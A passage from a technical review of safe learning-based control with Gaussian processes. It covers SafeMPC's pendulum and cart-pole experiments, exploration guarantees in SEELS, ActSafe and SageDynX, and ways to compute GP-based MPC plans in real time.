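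### Exploring the pendulum

The pendulum weighed 0.15 kg and was 0.5 m long, and a motor could push it in either direction. Koller and colleagues gave the GP some initial data by running the backup controller from 25 states inside the safe set. They then measured exploration by the mutual information between the collected data and g. This score depends on the data's locations and the kernel, so it does not show how accurate the learned model is.

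In the simpler version of the test, the researchers could reset the pendulum to any state before each measurement. The planner searched for the state and input with the largest σ among those from which a T-step plan led back to the safe set. The researchers took up to 300 measurements for each T from 1 to 5.

A horizon of T = 4 gave the best results. With T = 1, a single input had to bring the pendulum into the safe set, so the controller could measure only at states one step away from it. The measurements clustered around the upright position and soon added little information. With T = 5, the predicted ellipsoid at the end of the plan was often too large to fit in the safe set, which slowed exploration at the start.

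If the model were exact and the backup controller kept the state in the safe set, a longer horizon could not hurt, because the system could reach the safe set early and stay there. But when predictions are bounded by ellipsoids, staying there for extra steps can enlarge the predicted set. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the predicted set fit inside the safe set after a four-step plan but not after a five-step plan.

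The best horizon also changed during learning. The controller collected more information with short horizons at first, then with longer ones once the GP had learned enough to keep the ellipsoids small. Koller and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the horizon during operation, for example by lengthening it when the information gain levels off.

In the harder version, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. T = 4 was again best, and T = 5 was slightly worse. After 50 steps, T = 3 and T = 4 had gathered similar amounts of information, but by step 200 T = 4 had gathered clearly more.

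Experiments with this version also tested the value of a separate five-step performance trajectory. Without it, the objective counted only the uncertainty at the current state and the next input. Since the current state is fixed, this rewarded an informative push but not heading for an unexplored region. With the performance trajectory, the objective summed the predicted standard deviations over all five steps and included a penalty for moving away from the safety trajectory.

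Adding a performance trajectory increased the information gained at every safety horizon except T = 1. At T = 1, the shared first input already has to return the pendulum to the safe set, so the performance trajectory has little influence. Koller and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra freedom of a second trajectory, but the comparison also changed the objective from one step to five. Testing a controller that summed σ along the safety trajectory would have separated the two effects.

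### The cart-pole task

The cart started at position −2 and had to reach 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3.0, so it could overshoot the target by only 0.4. The pole started upright and was not allowed to reach the floor, at 90° on either side. The controller had no initial data, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* supplies a prerecorded dataset for its cart-pole task to ensure a safe start. Koller and colleagues do not specify how wrong the prior model of the cart-pole was, so it is hard to judge how much the GP had to learn.

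Each run consisted of eight episodes of 50 steps, with a GP update after every episode. Six repetitions gave 48 rollouts per setting. The baseline, cautious MPC, planned only the performance trajectory, under approximate probabilistic constraints, and had no stored plan to fall back on. SafeMPC used a safety horizon of T = 2. The table shows the results for three lengths H of the performance trajectory.

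| H | Cautious MPC, failed rollouts | Cautious MPC, cost | SafeMPC, failed rollouts | SafeMPC, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 282 | 0% | above 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% (9 of 48) | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The cost is the squared distance between the cart and the target, summed over the final episode. The printed formula also multiplies this sum by 0.1, but the costs in the table cannot include that factor, because even a cart that spent the whole episode at the far end of the rail would then have a cost of only 810. A cart that never moved would have a cost of about 1,080 without the factor, so SafeMPC with H = 5 was safe but made little or no progress on the task.

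### Two kinds of failure

With H = 5, cautious MPC failed because it planned only five steps ahead. A cart-pole needs more time to stop than a car does. To slow down without dropping the pole, the cart must first tilt the pole backwards by briefly speeding up towards the end of the rail. A five-step plan may not reach the rail limit until the cart no longer has room to do this.

With H = 15, the planner predicted far enough ahead to account for the limit, but the solver often seemed unable to find a plan that satisfied all the constraints. A longer plan has more constraints, and the predicted uncertainty grows along it. When the solver failed, cautious MPC had no verified input to apply. This may be why cautious MPC failed nine times at H = 15 and five times at H = 10, although the difference could easily be chance.

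SafeMPC addresses short-sightedness with the terminal constraint and solver failures with the stored plan. The experiment does not show how much each contributed, because Koller and colleagues did not test a cautious MPC with only one of these additions. Storing the last valid plan might alone have prevented many of the failures at H = 15, without any ellipsoids.

### The price of safety

SafeMPC's cost was about four times that of cautious MPC at H = 10 but only 7% higher at H = 15. Koller and colleagues do not explain this change. A likely reason is that the safety trajectory rules out hard pushes, because with T = 2 the cart must be able to return to the safe set with just one more input.

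A short plan that begins gently does not get the cart near the target. The saturating cost is almost flat far away, so such a plan costs hardly less than standing still. A 15-step plan can begin gently and still reach the target, so the best long plan probably starts with an input that the safety trajectory allows.

The cost comparison favours cautious MPC because it leaves out failed rollouts. It also covers only the final episode, so each average comes from at most six rollouts. A rough correction assumes that every failure has the same cost as an episode in which the cart never moves, and that the final episode fails as often as the others. The average cost of cautious MPC is then about 980 at H = 5, 260 at H = 10 and 327 at H = 15. With this correction, SafeMPC's average cost is half that of cautious MPC at H = 15 but still much higher at H = 10. On a real machine a crash could be far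 worse than an idle episode, which would favour SafeMPC further.

Koller and colleagues also ran SafeMPC without a performance trajectory, using the squared distance to the target along the safety trajectory as the objective. The controller found no reasonable strategy at any safety horizon from 1 to 4. As with the pendulum, this comparison changed several things at once, because the controller lost the performance trajectory, its longer horizon and the saturating cost. It does show that planning at most four steps ahead, with the plan required to end in the safe set, worked poorly for this task.

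With H = 15, the cost fell fairly steadily from episode to episode for safety horizons of T = 1 and T = 2, but fluctuated more for T = 3 and T = 4. Koller and colleagues suspect that a longer safety trajectory permits more aggressive manoeuvres. If the solver then finds no new plan, the controller follows the stored one back towards the safe set, and the cart has to recover before it can continue.

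On the pendulum, a safety horizon of T = 4 worked best because excursions far from the safe set produced useful new data. The cart gains little from an excursion that ends in a recovery. The best safety horizon therefore depends on the task as well as on the size of the ellipsoids, and Koller and colleagues note that other tasks may benefit from much longer horizons.

### How much zero failures prove

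The 48 rollouts without a failure call for the same caution as the earlier example of 20 laps without a collision. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, written for small medical trials, gives the exact formula. If n independent trials produce no failures, the limit π on the failure rate at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 48, π is 6.1%. Supporting a failure rate below 1% would take 299 rollouts without a failure.

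The rollouts were not independent, however. The eight episodes of a run share their data, and an error in the GP can persist between episodes. SafeMPC's theorem also bounds the probability of any violation during the entire operation, so the natural unit is a complete run. Six runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% per run. If the failure rate is the same for all three performance horizons, pooling them gives 18 runs and lowers this limit to 15%.

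The evidence that SafeMPC is safer than this version of cautious MPC is stronger. If both controllers had the same failure rate at H = 15 and the rollouts were independent, all nine failures would occur under cautious MPC only about 0.13% of the time. For the five failures at H = 10, the figure is 2.8%. Dependence between episodes weakens both results, but at H = 5 cautious MPC failed 42 times and SafeMPC never failed, which is hard to attribute to chance.

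These figures do not test the theorem itself, because Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 and so had no proven δ to compare with the observed failure rate. They also approximated the largest distance from the centre of each ellipsoid with a fixed number of iterations, four for the pendulum and 16 for the cart-pole. Stopping early can make the distance, and therefore the ellipsoid, slightly too small, but they considered the estimates accurate enough in practice.

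The 2019 tests also relied on the true dynamics for their backup controllers. In their 2018 paper, Koller and colleagues said they designed the pendulum's backup controller from the approximate prior model, but the safe set still came from the true region of attraction. Because the tests ran only in simulation, they do not cover sensor delays, wear or the need for the planner to finish in time.

### Later tests

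Several later studies examine parts of SafeMPC or related controllers. In their comparisons, Prajapat and colleagues and Dubied and colleagues recomputed SafeMPC's ellipsoids without running the whole controller. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) also implements an ellipsoidal prediction based on Lipschitz constants, to compare with its own method. The benchmark suite *safe-control-gym* (2021) includes a GP-based MPC, but it tightens its constraints according to the predicted uncertainty, as cautious MPC does.

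In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) ran SafeMPC on a pendulum of the same mass and length. They mainly wanted to test a faster approximation of the GP, but they also ran the controller with a standard GP. They replaced β = 2 with the theoretical multiplier for a norm bound of B = 20, which makes β more than ten times as large.

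The tests without resets used a horizon of 4, and the results were averaged over 50 random seeds. The planner's objective was the sum of σ along the safety trajectory, which the 2019 comparison did not include. The trajectories shown, from runs with 400 initial data points, stayed within the limits of about 72° to either side and 3 rad/s. A rigorous multiplier therefore does not necessarily prevent exploration.

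But the conditions were much more favourable than in 2019. The prior model's mass was only 0.7% too low, the simulated pendulum had no friction, and the measurement noise was just 0.00005 rad in the angle. Because β was more than ten times as large, σ had to be less than a tenth as large to give the same error band, which the 400 accurate measurements helped to achieve. Jagdt and colleagues also estimated B from noise-free samples of the true model error, which are not available for a real machine. The GP stayed fixed during the runs without resets, so these runs do not test whether the controller remains safe while it learns.

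Researchers can repeat the original tests with the published code, which was last changed in August 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Exploration with MPC and Gaussian process models*. The description in the 2019 paper is not quite sufficient. According to the paper, the pendulum falls beyond a certain angle because the torque cannot exceed 1. But with the printed mass and length, gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 N m, so a motor with a limit of 1 N m could lift the pendulum from rest at any angle. The original simulation may have scaled the torque differently, in which case a simulation built from the printed values would be an easier test.

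## Learning enough to act near-optimally

SafeMPC's theorem guarantees safety but not progress. With a short performance horizon, the cart in the earlier tests never crashed but hardly moved towards its target. Collecting more data does not always help, because a cautious controller may keep measuring where its model is already accurate. If a car has driven only slow laps, its model's predictions for fast cornering remain uncertain, so the planner keeps rejecting fast cornering and never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty.

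A performance guarantee must rule out this deadlock by showing that whenever the model is too poor for good performance, the controller can find a safe measurement that improves it. The guarantee must also bound how many such measurements the controller needs.

### Earlier guarantees

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) presents SEELS, an algorithm that alternates between exploring and attempting the task. In one example, a space robot picks up a payload of unknown mass. SEELS first checks whether the robot can reach its goal safely under every model that is still plausible. If so, the robot goes there. Otherwise it makes an informative excursion, returns to the safe set and checks again. The probability of ever breaking a constraint stays below δ, however long this takes.

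The model in SEELS is a neural network trained on many similar systems, and only its last layer adapts during operation. The model is therefore a GP with a finite number of learned features, and its theoretical β is small enough to use in practice. However, the proof assumes that the goal eventually becomes safely reachable. In Lew and colleagues' experiments, this happened whenever the task was truly feasible. They did not quantify how much performance the robot loses by exploring first and acting later.

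In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) proved that exploration finishes when a robot knows its own dynamics exactly and has to learn where the obstacles are instead. The robot visits only states that are safe with high probability and from which it can return, and it measures where the GP's band is at least ε wide. After a limited number of measurements, no such states remain, and the robot has found essentially everything it can safely reach and return from. The proof does not cover systems that cannot approach a boundary and turn back, such as a pendulum that rotates in only one direction.

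The SageMPC algorithm explores only as far as a goal requires. It stops exploring once the best goal already known to be safe is at least as good as the best goal that might be safe. It must steer the robot to a chosen measurement location, which is impossible if the dynamics are unknown.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns unknown dynamics. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs whichever safe policy could lead through the most uncertain states, and it adds policies to the set as the model improves. It maximises the reward only after these episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode respects the safety limit and the final policy is within ε of the best policy that can be reached by expanding the set this way.

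In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tests with GPs, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten learning episodes, while a version that planned with only the GP mean incurred some. ActSafe ended with a lower reward, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution. For tasks with camera images, they replaced the GP with neural networks and allowed 200,000 initial steps in which safety did not count.

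ActSafe resets the system after every episode. Like *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it limits only the expected total cost of an episode. If each collision adds 1 to this cost and the limit is 0.1, a policy may crash in one episode out of ten. The number of episodes proven to suffice also grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

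SageDynX, which Prajapat and colleagues published in 2025, combines unknown dynamics, constraints that hold at all times and a performance guarantee, without resets.

| Algorithm | What it learns | Resets | Safety limit | Performance guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC | Dynamics | Not required | All constraints at all times | None |
| SEELS | Dynamics | Not required | All constraints at all times | Reaches the goal if it becomes safely reachable |
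| SageMPC | Constraints | Not required | All constraints at all times | Close to the best safely reachable goal |
| ActSafe | Dynamics | After every episode | Expected cost per episode | Within ε of the best policy it can reach by expansion |
| SageDynX | Dynamics | Not required | All constraints at all times | Close to the best safe reward over H steps |

### Safe for every model, informative under one

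SageDynX keeps a set of plausible models, which contains every function that lies inside all the GP bands computed so far. It sorts policies by how they perform under these models:

- A policy is pessimistically safe if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set under every plausible model and every possible disturbance.
- A policy is optimistically safe if it does so under at least one plausible model, while keeping a margin of ε from every constraint.

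As long as the true dynamics lie in the bands, every pessimistically safe policy is truly safe, and every policy that is truly safe with margin ε is optimistically safe. Learning enlarges the set of pessimistically safe policies and shrinks the set of optimistically safe ones.

When the dynamics are unknown, the controller cannot guarantee that its inputs will lead to an informative state. SageDynX therefore requires its policy to be pessimistically safe, but needs only one plausible model to predict that the policy will reach a state with large uncertainty.

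Suppose a car on a wet road has a plan that is safe for every plausible level of grip. Under the model with the most grip, the car reaches 18 m/s, a speed at which the GP is very uncertain. If the car reaches that speed, it gets the planned measurement. If it reaches only 15 m/s, the high-grip model was wrong somewhere along the way. Two plausible models can differ greatly only where the GP's confidence band is wide, so the car has still passed through an uncertain state and taken a measurement there.

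Optimism in SageDynX only affects where the controller aims, since every plan must still be safe under all the plausible models.

### The SageDynX algorithm

Let w(x, u) = 2βσ(x, u) be the full width of the GP's band, taken for the most uncertain state component. The algorithm uses two thresholds. A measurement counts as informative if w is at least ε_c where the controller takes it. A plan must aim for a larger uncertainty, ε_d, because the system may not follow the predicted path. Each round has these steps:

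1. Solve the optimistic problem. Over all starting states in the safe set, all plausible models and all optimistically safe policies, find the highest expected reward over H steps.
2. Solve the pessimistic problem. Over all starting states in the safe set and all pessimistically safe policies that keep a small extra margin, find the highest reward that the controller can guarantee.
3. If the guaranteed reward is close enough to the optimistic one, return to the safe set, move to the best starting state and run the pessimistic policy. Learning is then complete.
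4. Otherwise, look for a pessimistically safe policy from the current state that reaches w ≥ ε_d under some plausible model. Among such policies, prefer those that are useful for the task.
5. If such a policy exists, run it until the system has taken an informative measurement. If none exists, follow the previous plan back to the safe set and search again from there.
6. Update the model with all the new data and start the next round from the current state.

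The last step makes resets unnecessary. As in SafeMPC, a way back to the safe set always exists. According to Prajapat and colleagues, the proof needs the forced return in step 5, but it typically does not occur in practice.

The guaranteed reward in step 2 is the reward under the GP mean, minus a penalty for uncertainty along the predicted path. If L limits how much the dynamics can stretch a deviation in one step, and L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state, the penalty is

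L_r Σ_h Σ_{i≤h} Lⁱ w(xᵢ, uᵢ), with h running from 0 to H − 1.

The inner sum bounds how far the true path can drift from the predicted one, and L_r converts this drift into lost reward.

Suppose the optimistic problem gives a reward of 100, the pessimistic one 60, and the stopping rule allows a gap of 5. The gap is 40, so the controller keeps exploring. After more measurements the values are 92 and 88, a gap of 4, so it stops. No policy that is safe with the required margin can earn more than 92, and the chosen one earns at least 88, apart from a small loss when the system moves to its starting state. The model may still be poor elsewhere, for example at predicting how a racing car handles in reverse.

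These two problems determine only when to stop, so the controller need not solve them in every round. The task-related preference in step 4 guides the exploration, for example by favouring measurements close to the optimistic path. The designer can choose this preference freely, because the proof relies only on the constraints.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Prajapat and colleagues makes five assumptions:

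- Each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most a known B, and the noise is sub-Gaussian and never exceeds a known limit η.
- The dynamics, the band width w, the reward and the policies are all Lipschitz continuous.
- The controller starts in a safe set that it can hold under every plausible model. Within this set, it can also steer every plausible model from any state to any other in at most ΔH steps.
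- The product β²γ grows more slowly than the number of updates n, where γ is the information capacity.
- Inside the safe set, w is already at most ε_c for every input.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then satisfies its constraints at all times, the algorithm stops after at most n* updates, and the policy it returns satisfies

J(returned policy) ≥ J(best safe policy) − Kε.

J is the expected reward under the true dynamics. The benchmark is the best H-step policy that keeps a margin of ε from the constraints, starting from the best state in the safe set. The constant K depends on the horizon and the Lipschitz constants.

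The limit n* is the largest whole number n for which

n / (βₙ² γₙ) ≤ 8H_c / (ε_c² ln(1 + H_c/λ²)).

Here H_c = H + ΔH is the length of an exploration plan and λ is the noise level. The formula comes from counting informative measurements. Each update includes at least one measurement with w ≥ ε_c, so after n updates the sum of all squared widths is at least nε_c². That sum is at most a constant times β²γ, which grows more slowly than n, so the updates must end.

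The limit is finite but can be very large. With H_c = 10, ε_c = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, and with β fixed at 7.4 and γ at 10 as in the earlier example, the formula gives a limit of 38 million updates. The true limit is higher because β and γ grow with the data. This is the worst case, in which the controller has to learn the dynamics everywhere it can safely go. The stopping rule may end the process far sooner.

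### The cost of a long horizon

The planning threshold ε_d has to be large enough that a plan aimed at w ≥ ε_d always yields a measurement with w ≥ ε_c. Suppose that w stayed below ε_c along the whole true path. Let D(h) be the distance between the true and the predicted path after h steps, and let L_w limit how fast w changes with the state. Then

D(h+1) ≤ L·D(h) + (ε_c + L_w·D(h)) + η.

The first term carries the old deviation forward. The bracket bounds the model error at the predicted state, which may be more uncertain than the true state because it is a distance D(h) away. The last term is the noise. Starting from D(0) = 0, the distance is at most (ε_c + η) times the sum of (L + L_w)ᵏ for k from 0 to H_c − 1. If the threshold is

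ε_d = ε_c + L_w · Σ (L + L_w)ᵏ · (ε_c + η),

then w at the predicted state would have to be below ε_d, which contradicts the plan. At least one measurement on the true path is therefore informative.

The paper's main text gives this formula with Lᵏ, but the proof in its appendix uses (L + L_w)ᵏ. For L = 1.1, L_w = 0.1, ε_c = 0.01, no noise and a horizon of 30, the main-text version gives 0.17 and the appendix version gives 1.2. The table uses the appendix version, and its last column shows the smallest margin ε for which the paper proves complete exploration, assuming the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

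| Horizon H_c | Largest drift from the predicted path | Planning threshold ε_d | Required margin ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.036 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 147 |
| 30 | 11.8 | 1.2 | about 5,600 |

Increasing the horizon from 10 to 30 raises the threshold 33-fold and the margin about 1,500-fold. Even at a horizon of 10, the margin is 3.7, so the theorem compares the result only with policies that stay at least 3.7 units from every constraint. If the unit is a metre, a traffic lane is too narrow for any such policy. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require dividing ε_c by about 37, which raises the limit on updates at least 1,400-fold.

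The reward guarantee is similarly loose. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, L_r is 1 and the horizon is 10, so no policy can earn more than 10. Under the printed stopping rule, the algorithm can then stop with a gap of 6.4 between the optimistic and the guaranteed reward. The proof that it eventually stops requires a gap of almost 9, because it again involves the larger sum.

These values depend strongly on L. With L = 0.8 and L_w = 0.1, the sum never exceeds 10 and ε_d stays below 0.02 at any horizon. A good feedback controller or a suitable distance measure, such as the contraction metrics described earlier, can bring L below 1.

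A small L_w is harder to achieve. Near an isolated, precise measurement, w can rise at a rate of almost 2β√a/ℓ. With β = 7.4 and a length scale of ℓ = 1, this rate stays below 0.1 only if the prior standard deviation √a is below about 0.007, so the prior model would already have to be very good.

Prajapat and colleagues also ask how far any algorithm could improve on theirs. For the squared-exponential kernel and d state components, every algorithm with such a guarantee needs a number of samples that grows at least like

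(λ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2).

SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2d) samples, which matches the lower limit except in the power of the logarithm. For the rougher Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the lower limit grows like (λ²/ε²)(B/ε)^(d/ν), and the gap between it and SageDynX's upper bound is larger. With four state components and ν = 2.5, halving ε raises this lower limit about 12-fold.

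The proof of these lower limits uses a simple system, in which the next state depends only on the input and the reward equals the state. Learning to control it amounts to finding the best input from noisy trials. The horizon is only two steps, so the result does not show whether the exponential growth with the horizon can be avoided. Kakade and colleagues obtained polynomial growth in 2020, but for systems without constraints and under different assumptions.

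### Tests on a simulated drone and race car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two tracking tasks, with ten random seeds each. A drone with six state components had to follow a heart-shaped path in wind, and a car with four had to follow an elliptical track between two boundaries. The planning horizon was 31 steps, which is 3.1 s for the drone and 1.9 s for the car. The planner used 15 sampled functions to make plans safe for the whole set of models, following their sampling approach. It was fast enough for real-time control.

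The experiments measured regret, the distance between the vehicle and one controlled with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, added up over time. The first baseline used only the prior data and never updated its model. The second explored for a fixed period, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, and then pursued the task with the learned model.

SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret in both tasks. It deviated from the ideal path while gathering data, then moved closer to that path. The drone without learning soon failed to track its path. The two-stage controllers accumulated most of their regret while exploring. No run of SageDynX violated a constraint. In a third test, on a pendulum, it also had much lower regret than the controller without learning.

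The comparison omits an important baseline, a safe controller that pursues the reward and updates its model with whatever data it collects. Without it, the tests cannot separate the benefit of seeking informative states from the benefit of updating the model at all. The two-stage controller's result also depends on how long it had to explore. For the drone, 500 steps was one complete pass along the reference path.

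The learning problems were fairly easy. The drone's model was a weighted sum of 21 known functions and the car's was a weighted sum of nine, so the controllers only had to learn the weights. A measurement in one corner can therefore improve predictions around the whole track, whereas with a short-length-scale GP it would only improve predictions nearby. Only the pendulum test used an ordinary GP.

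The tests also left out parts of the safety argument. Prajapat and colleagues omitted the extra margin around each predicted path that is needed when the number of sampled functions is finite, and they chose that number by checking that the samples covered the predicted states well. By the earlier calculation, 15 samples leave a 12.5% chance that another random function falls outside their range for a given quantity. The absence of violations therefore supports the practical algorithm, but not the probability in the theorem.

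### Limits of the guarantee

The first limit is the hard bound on the noise, which can make the controller very cautious. Noise also restricts how small the margin ε can be. In the example with L = 1.1 and a horizon of 10, a noise bound of 0.001 forces ε above 0.31, no matter how many measurements the controller takes. Prajapat and colleagues suggest stochastic predictions as a remedy, but the safety guarantee would then be weaker.

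The reward guarantee covers only H steps, although safety holds at all times. A policy that is nearly optimal over the next two seconds may enter a corner badly and lose time over the whole lap. The policies in the comparison must also end in the safe set after H steps, which creates the same bias against fast driving as SafeMPC's terminal constraint. Extending the reward guarantee to an unlimited horizon remains an open problem.

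SageDynX can find only those safe policies that it can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies. For example, a motorcycle approaching a ditch can stop in time at low speed and could clear the ditch at 25 m/s, but would fall in at any speed in between. The jump is safe, yet no gradual increase in speed leads to it safely. The theorem leaves such policies out of the comparison, as would any similar theorem about a method that explores only through safe policies.

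The last assumption is that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c. This must hold for every allowed input, including hard steering and full throttle, and for any region the controller later adds to the safe set. The example above needed an ε_c well below 0.01 for a useful margin, so the designer would need a very accurate model of the dynamics there before learning begins. A small safe set makes this easier, but every plan must then provably return to a smaller target.

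## Computing the plan in time

None of the safety proofs limits how long the computer may take to find a plan. But if the controller of a car on a track replans every 20 ms, it has to finish each plan within 20 ms.

### Where the time goes

A GP with n data points uses a triangular factor of the n × n matrix Kₙ + λ²I. Computing this factor takes roughly n³/3 arithmetic operations. Once it is stored, computing the mean at a new input takes a number of operations proportional to n, and computing the variance takes about n².

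With 400 data points, factoring a GP's kernel matrix takes 21 million operations, and computing one variance from the factor takes 160,000. The controller recomputes the factor only when the data change, but it computes variances at every step of the plan, for every GP and in every solver iteration. Three GPs, a 50-step plan and ten iterations require 1,500 variances, or 240 million operations. Doubling the data multiplies the number of operations by eight for the factor and by four for the variances.

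Sequential quadratic programming (SQP), the usual solver, also needs the derivatives of every constraint. The covariance recursion of cautious MPC already contains the first derivatives of the GP mean, so differentiating it requires second derivatives of the mean as well as derivatives of the variance.

The covariances also enlarge the optimisation problem. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (Lahr, Zanelli and colleagues, 2022) counts d + m + (d² + d)/2 unknowns per step for d state components and m inputs. A race car with nine state components and three inputs has 57 unknowns per step, compared with 12 if the solver handles only the means and inputs. The work per iteration grows with the cube of this number, so including the covariances multiplies the work by about 107. Linearising the predictions is therefore often not enough for real-time control,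 as *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* points out.

### Leaving out the costly derivatives

Zero-order optimisation removes the covariances from the solver's unknowns. Researchers first developed it for stochastic and robust MPC, and Lahr and colleagues adapted it to GPs. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Take the current guess for the mean states and the inputs.
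2. Run the covariance recursion along this guess and compute the safety margins.
3. Hold the margins fixed and solve for better means and inputs.

The solver computes the margin at its current guess, holds it fixed while finding the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose it must find the largest position m with m + margin ≤ 1, where the margin is 0.2 + 0.4m because the data become sparser as m increases. At a first guess of 0, the margin is 0.2, so the next guess is 0.8. The margin there is 0.52, which gives 0.48. The next guesses are 0.608 and 0.557, and the sequence settles at the exact answer, 0.571. If the margin were 0.2 + 1.2m, each correction would overshoot by more than the last and the guesses would never settle. Lahr and colleagues prove that the method keeps the solver's usual local convergence if the GP covariance and the noise are small enough.

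Once the guess stops changing, the margins are the ones computed for the plan itself, so the plan satisfies the constraints of the full problem. It is generally not the best such plan, because the solver ignores how its choices affect the margins. A car controlled this way slows down only because the wider margins push it towards the centre line. The solver does not account for the smaller margins that the car would have if it drove slowly through well-explored states. An exploration objective that rewards a large σ would still need the derivatives of σ.

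The work per iteration now grows with d³ instead of d⁶. An older shortcut, which Hewing and colleagues used for their miniature race cars, requires just as little computation but takes the margins from the previous time step's plan. If the target changes suddenly, those margins were computed for a trajectory that the car will no longer follow, and the new plan can violate its own constraints. Zero-order optimisation avoids this problem, but it still relies on the Gaussian recursion, which has no proven limit on violations.

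### Connecting a GP to a fast solver

Part of the delay comes from software. Researchers usually build GPs in Python libraries such as PyTorch, but acados, a widely used package of fast solvers for control, takes models written as symbolic formulas in another tool, CasADi. Many teams have therefore rewritten their GPs in CasADi by hand.

Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024), in *L4acados*, present software that makes this unnecessary. It uses the fact that an SQP iteration needs only the values and slopes of the model at the current guess. L4acados gives the solver a linear model,

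x(t+1) = A(t) x(t) + B(t) u(t) + c(t),

and overwrites A, B and c before every iteration. Python code evaluates the GP and its slopes at all steps of the plan in one batch, and L4acados adds the contribution of the prior model. The solver then produces the same sequence of guesses as with the original model, provided that it does not use second derivatives of the dynamics. L4acados therefore does not weaken a guarantee.

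In tests with neural networks of increasing size, L4acados was noticeably faster than L4CasADi, which compiles PyTorch models into CasADi, for horizons of ten steps or more, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. With L4CasADi, acados evaluates the steps of the plan one after another, so the time grows in proportion to the horizon. Running the network on a graphics processor or on ten processor cores sped up networks of 20 layers slightly but slowed smaller ones slightly, so parallel hardware helps only when the model requires enough computation.

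L4acados also supports the real-time iteration, which runs a single SQP iteration per time step and splits it in two. The controller does the GP computations before the next measurement arrives and solves only the remaining quadratic problem afterwards. In a racing simulation with 400 data points, the first part took 9.5 ms and the second, which determines how quickly the car reacts to a new measurement, took 2.4 ms.

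The team then tested the software on two real vehicles. A miniature car at 1:24 scale stayed near the centre line when its GP had no data. With 400 points from that run, it drove faster and took sharper corners, and a version that learned online drove similarly by its sixth lap. A full-size car performed a double lane change at 30 km/h. It tracked the path poorly with a basic prior model, and accurately with a GP trained on 136 points from the same manoeuvre. Each plan took 8.2 ms on a laptop, within the 20 ms control cycle. This is good evidence that the method runs in time on a real car, but the GP was tested only on the manoeuvre it was trained on.

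### Fewer data points

The racing simulation also compared several ways of handling the data. The car had nine state components, and the GP corrected three of them. The controller had 33 ms per step. All rows except the last use one solver iteration per step.

| GP in the planner | Time per plan | Laps in 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 6.6 ms | 15.7 |
| 400 points, fixed | 11.9 ms | 19.4 |
| 100 points, updated at every step | 16.5 ms | 17.2 |
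| 400 points, summarised by 10 inducing points | 35.5 ms | 19.4 |
| 400 points, fixed, solved to convergence | 238.9 ms | 20.1 |

Updating a GP with 100 points took longer than using a fixed one with 400, even though the software adjusted the triangular factor instead of recomputing it. Lahr and colleagues put the real-time limit for online updates at roughly 100 points. The simulator ran at 50% of real time for the single-iteration controllers and at 1.5% for the last controller, so even the slow controllers could finish computing their plans.

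Capping the data can invalidate the error band, because β covers all updates at once only if the controller keeps its old measurements. Koller and colleagues keep the 150 most informative points, which can mean dropping earlier ones. Their rule can also make the choice of a point depend on later states, which depend on the earlier measurement noise, and the formula for β does not cover such a selection. Dubied and colleagues' 200-point cap avoids this problem.

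A controller could learn for longer by keeping only some measurements, for instance those where σ exceeds a threshold. If it decides whether to keep each measurement before the value is observed, and never deletes a point, the data sets stay nested and the noise still has zero mean given the past, so the bound applies.

Random replacement, which the online version in the table uses, needs a larger multiplier. One option is to give the k-th update 6/(π²k²) of the failure probability δ, since these fractions add up to 1. For B = 2, a log-determinant of 20 and δ = 0.05, β then rises from 7.1 to 10.0 by the 10,000th update. This works only if the random choice does not depend on the measured values.

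Sparse GPs keep all n data points but summarise them through m inducing points. Fitting then takes on the order of nm² operations, and computing each variance takes about m². In the table, the controller with the sparse GP completed as many laps as the one with the exact GP but took three times as long to compute. It moved the ten inducing points along the planned trajectory at every step, which required a new matrix factor, whereas the controller with the exact GP reused its old one. Sparse GPs are more useful with thousands of data points or with inducing points that stay in place.

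Sparse GPs also weaken the guarantee, because the error bounds apply to the mean and σ of the exact GP. In the type of sparse GP used here, σ can fall towards zero far from the inducing points, where the true uncertainty is largest. To get a proven δ, a designer would have to bound the approximation error and add it to the band.

### Reported timings and the real-time budget

The next table compares the planners with reported computation times and hardware. The processors differ, and most of the figures are for one solver iteration, so the last two columns matter more than the ranking.

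| Planner and system | State components | Horizon | GP data | Hardware | Time | Control period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4acados, full-size car | 10 | 20 steps | 136 points | HP ZBook laptop | 8.2 ± 1.4 ms, one iteration | 20 ms |
| Contraction tube, simulated quadrotor | 6 | 50 steps | 52 points | Laptop, Ryzen 7 PRO 6850U | 51.2 ms per iteration | 150 ms |
| The same with online updates | 6 | 50 steps | Up to 10 GPs of up to 200 points | Same laptop | 89.1 ms per iteration | 150 ms |
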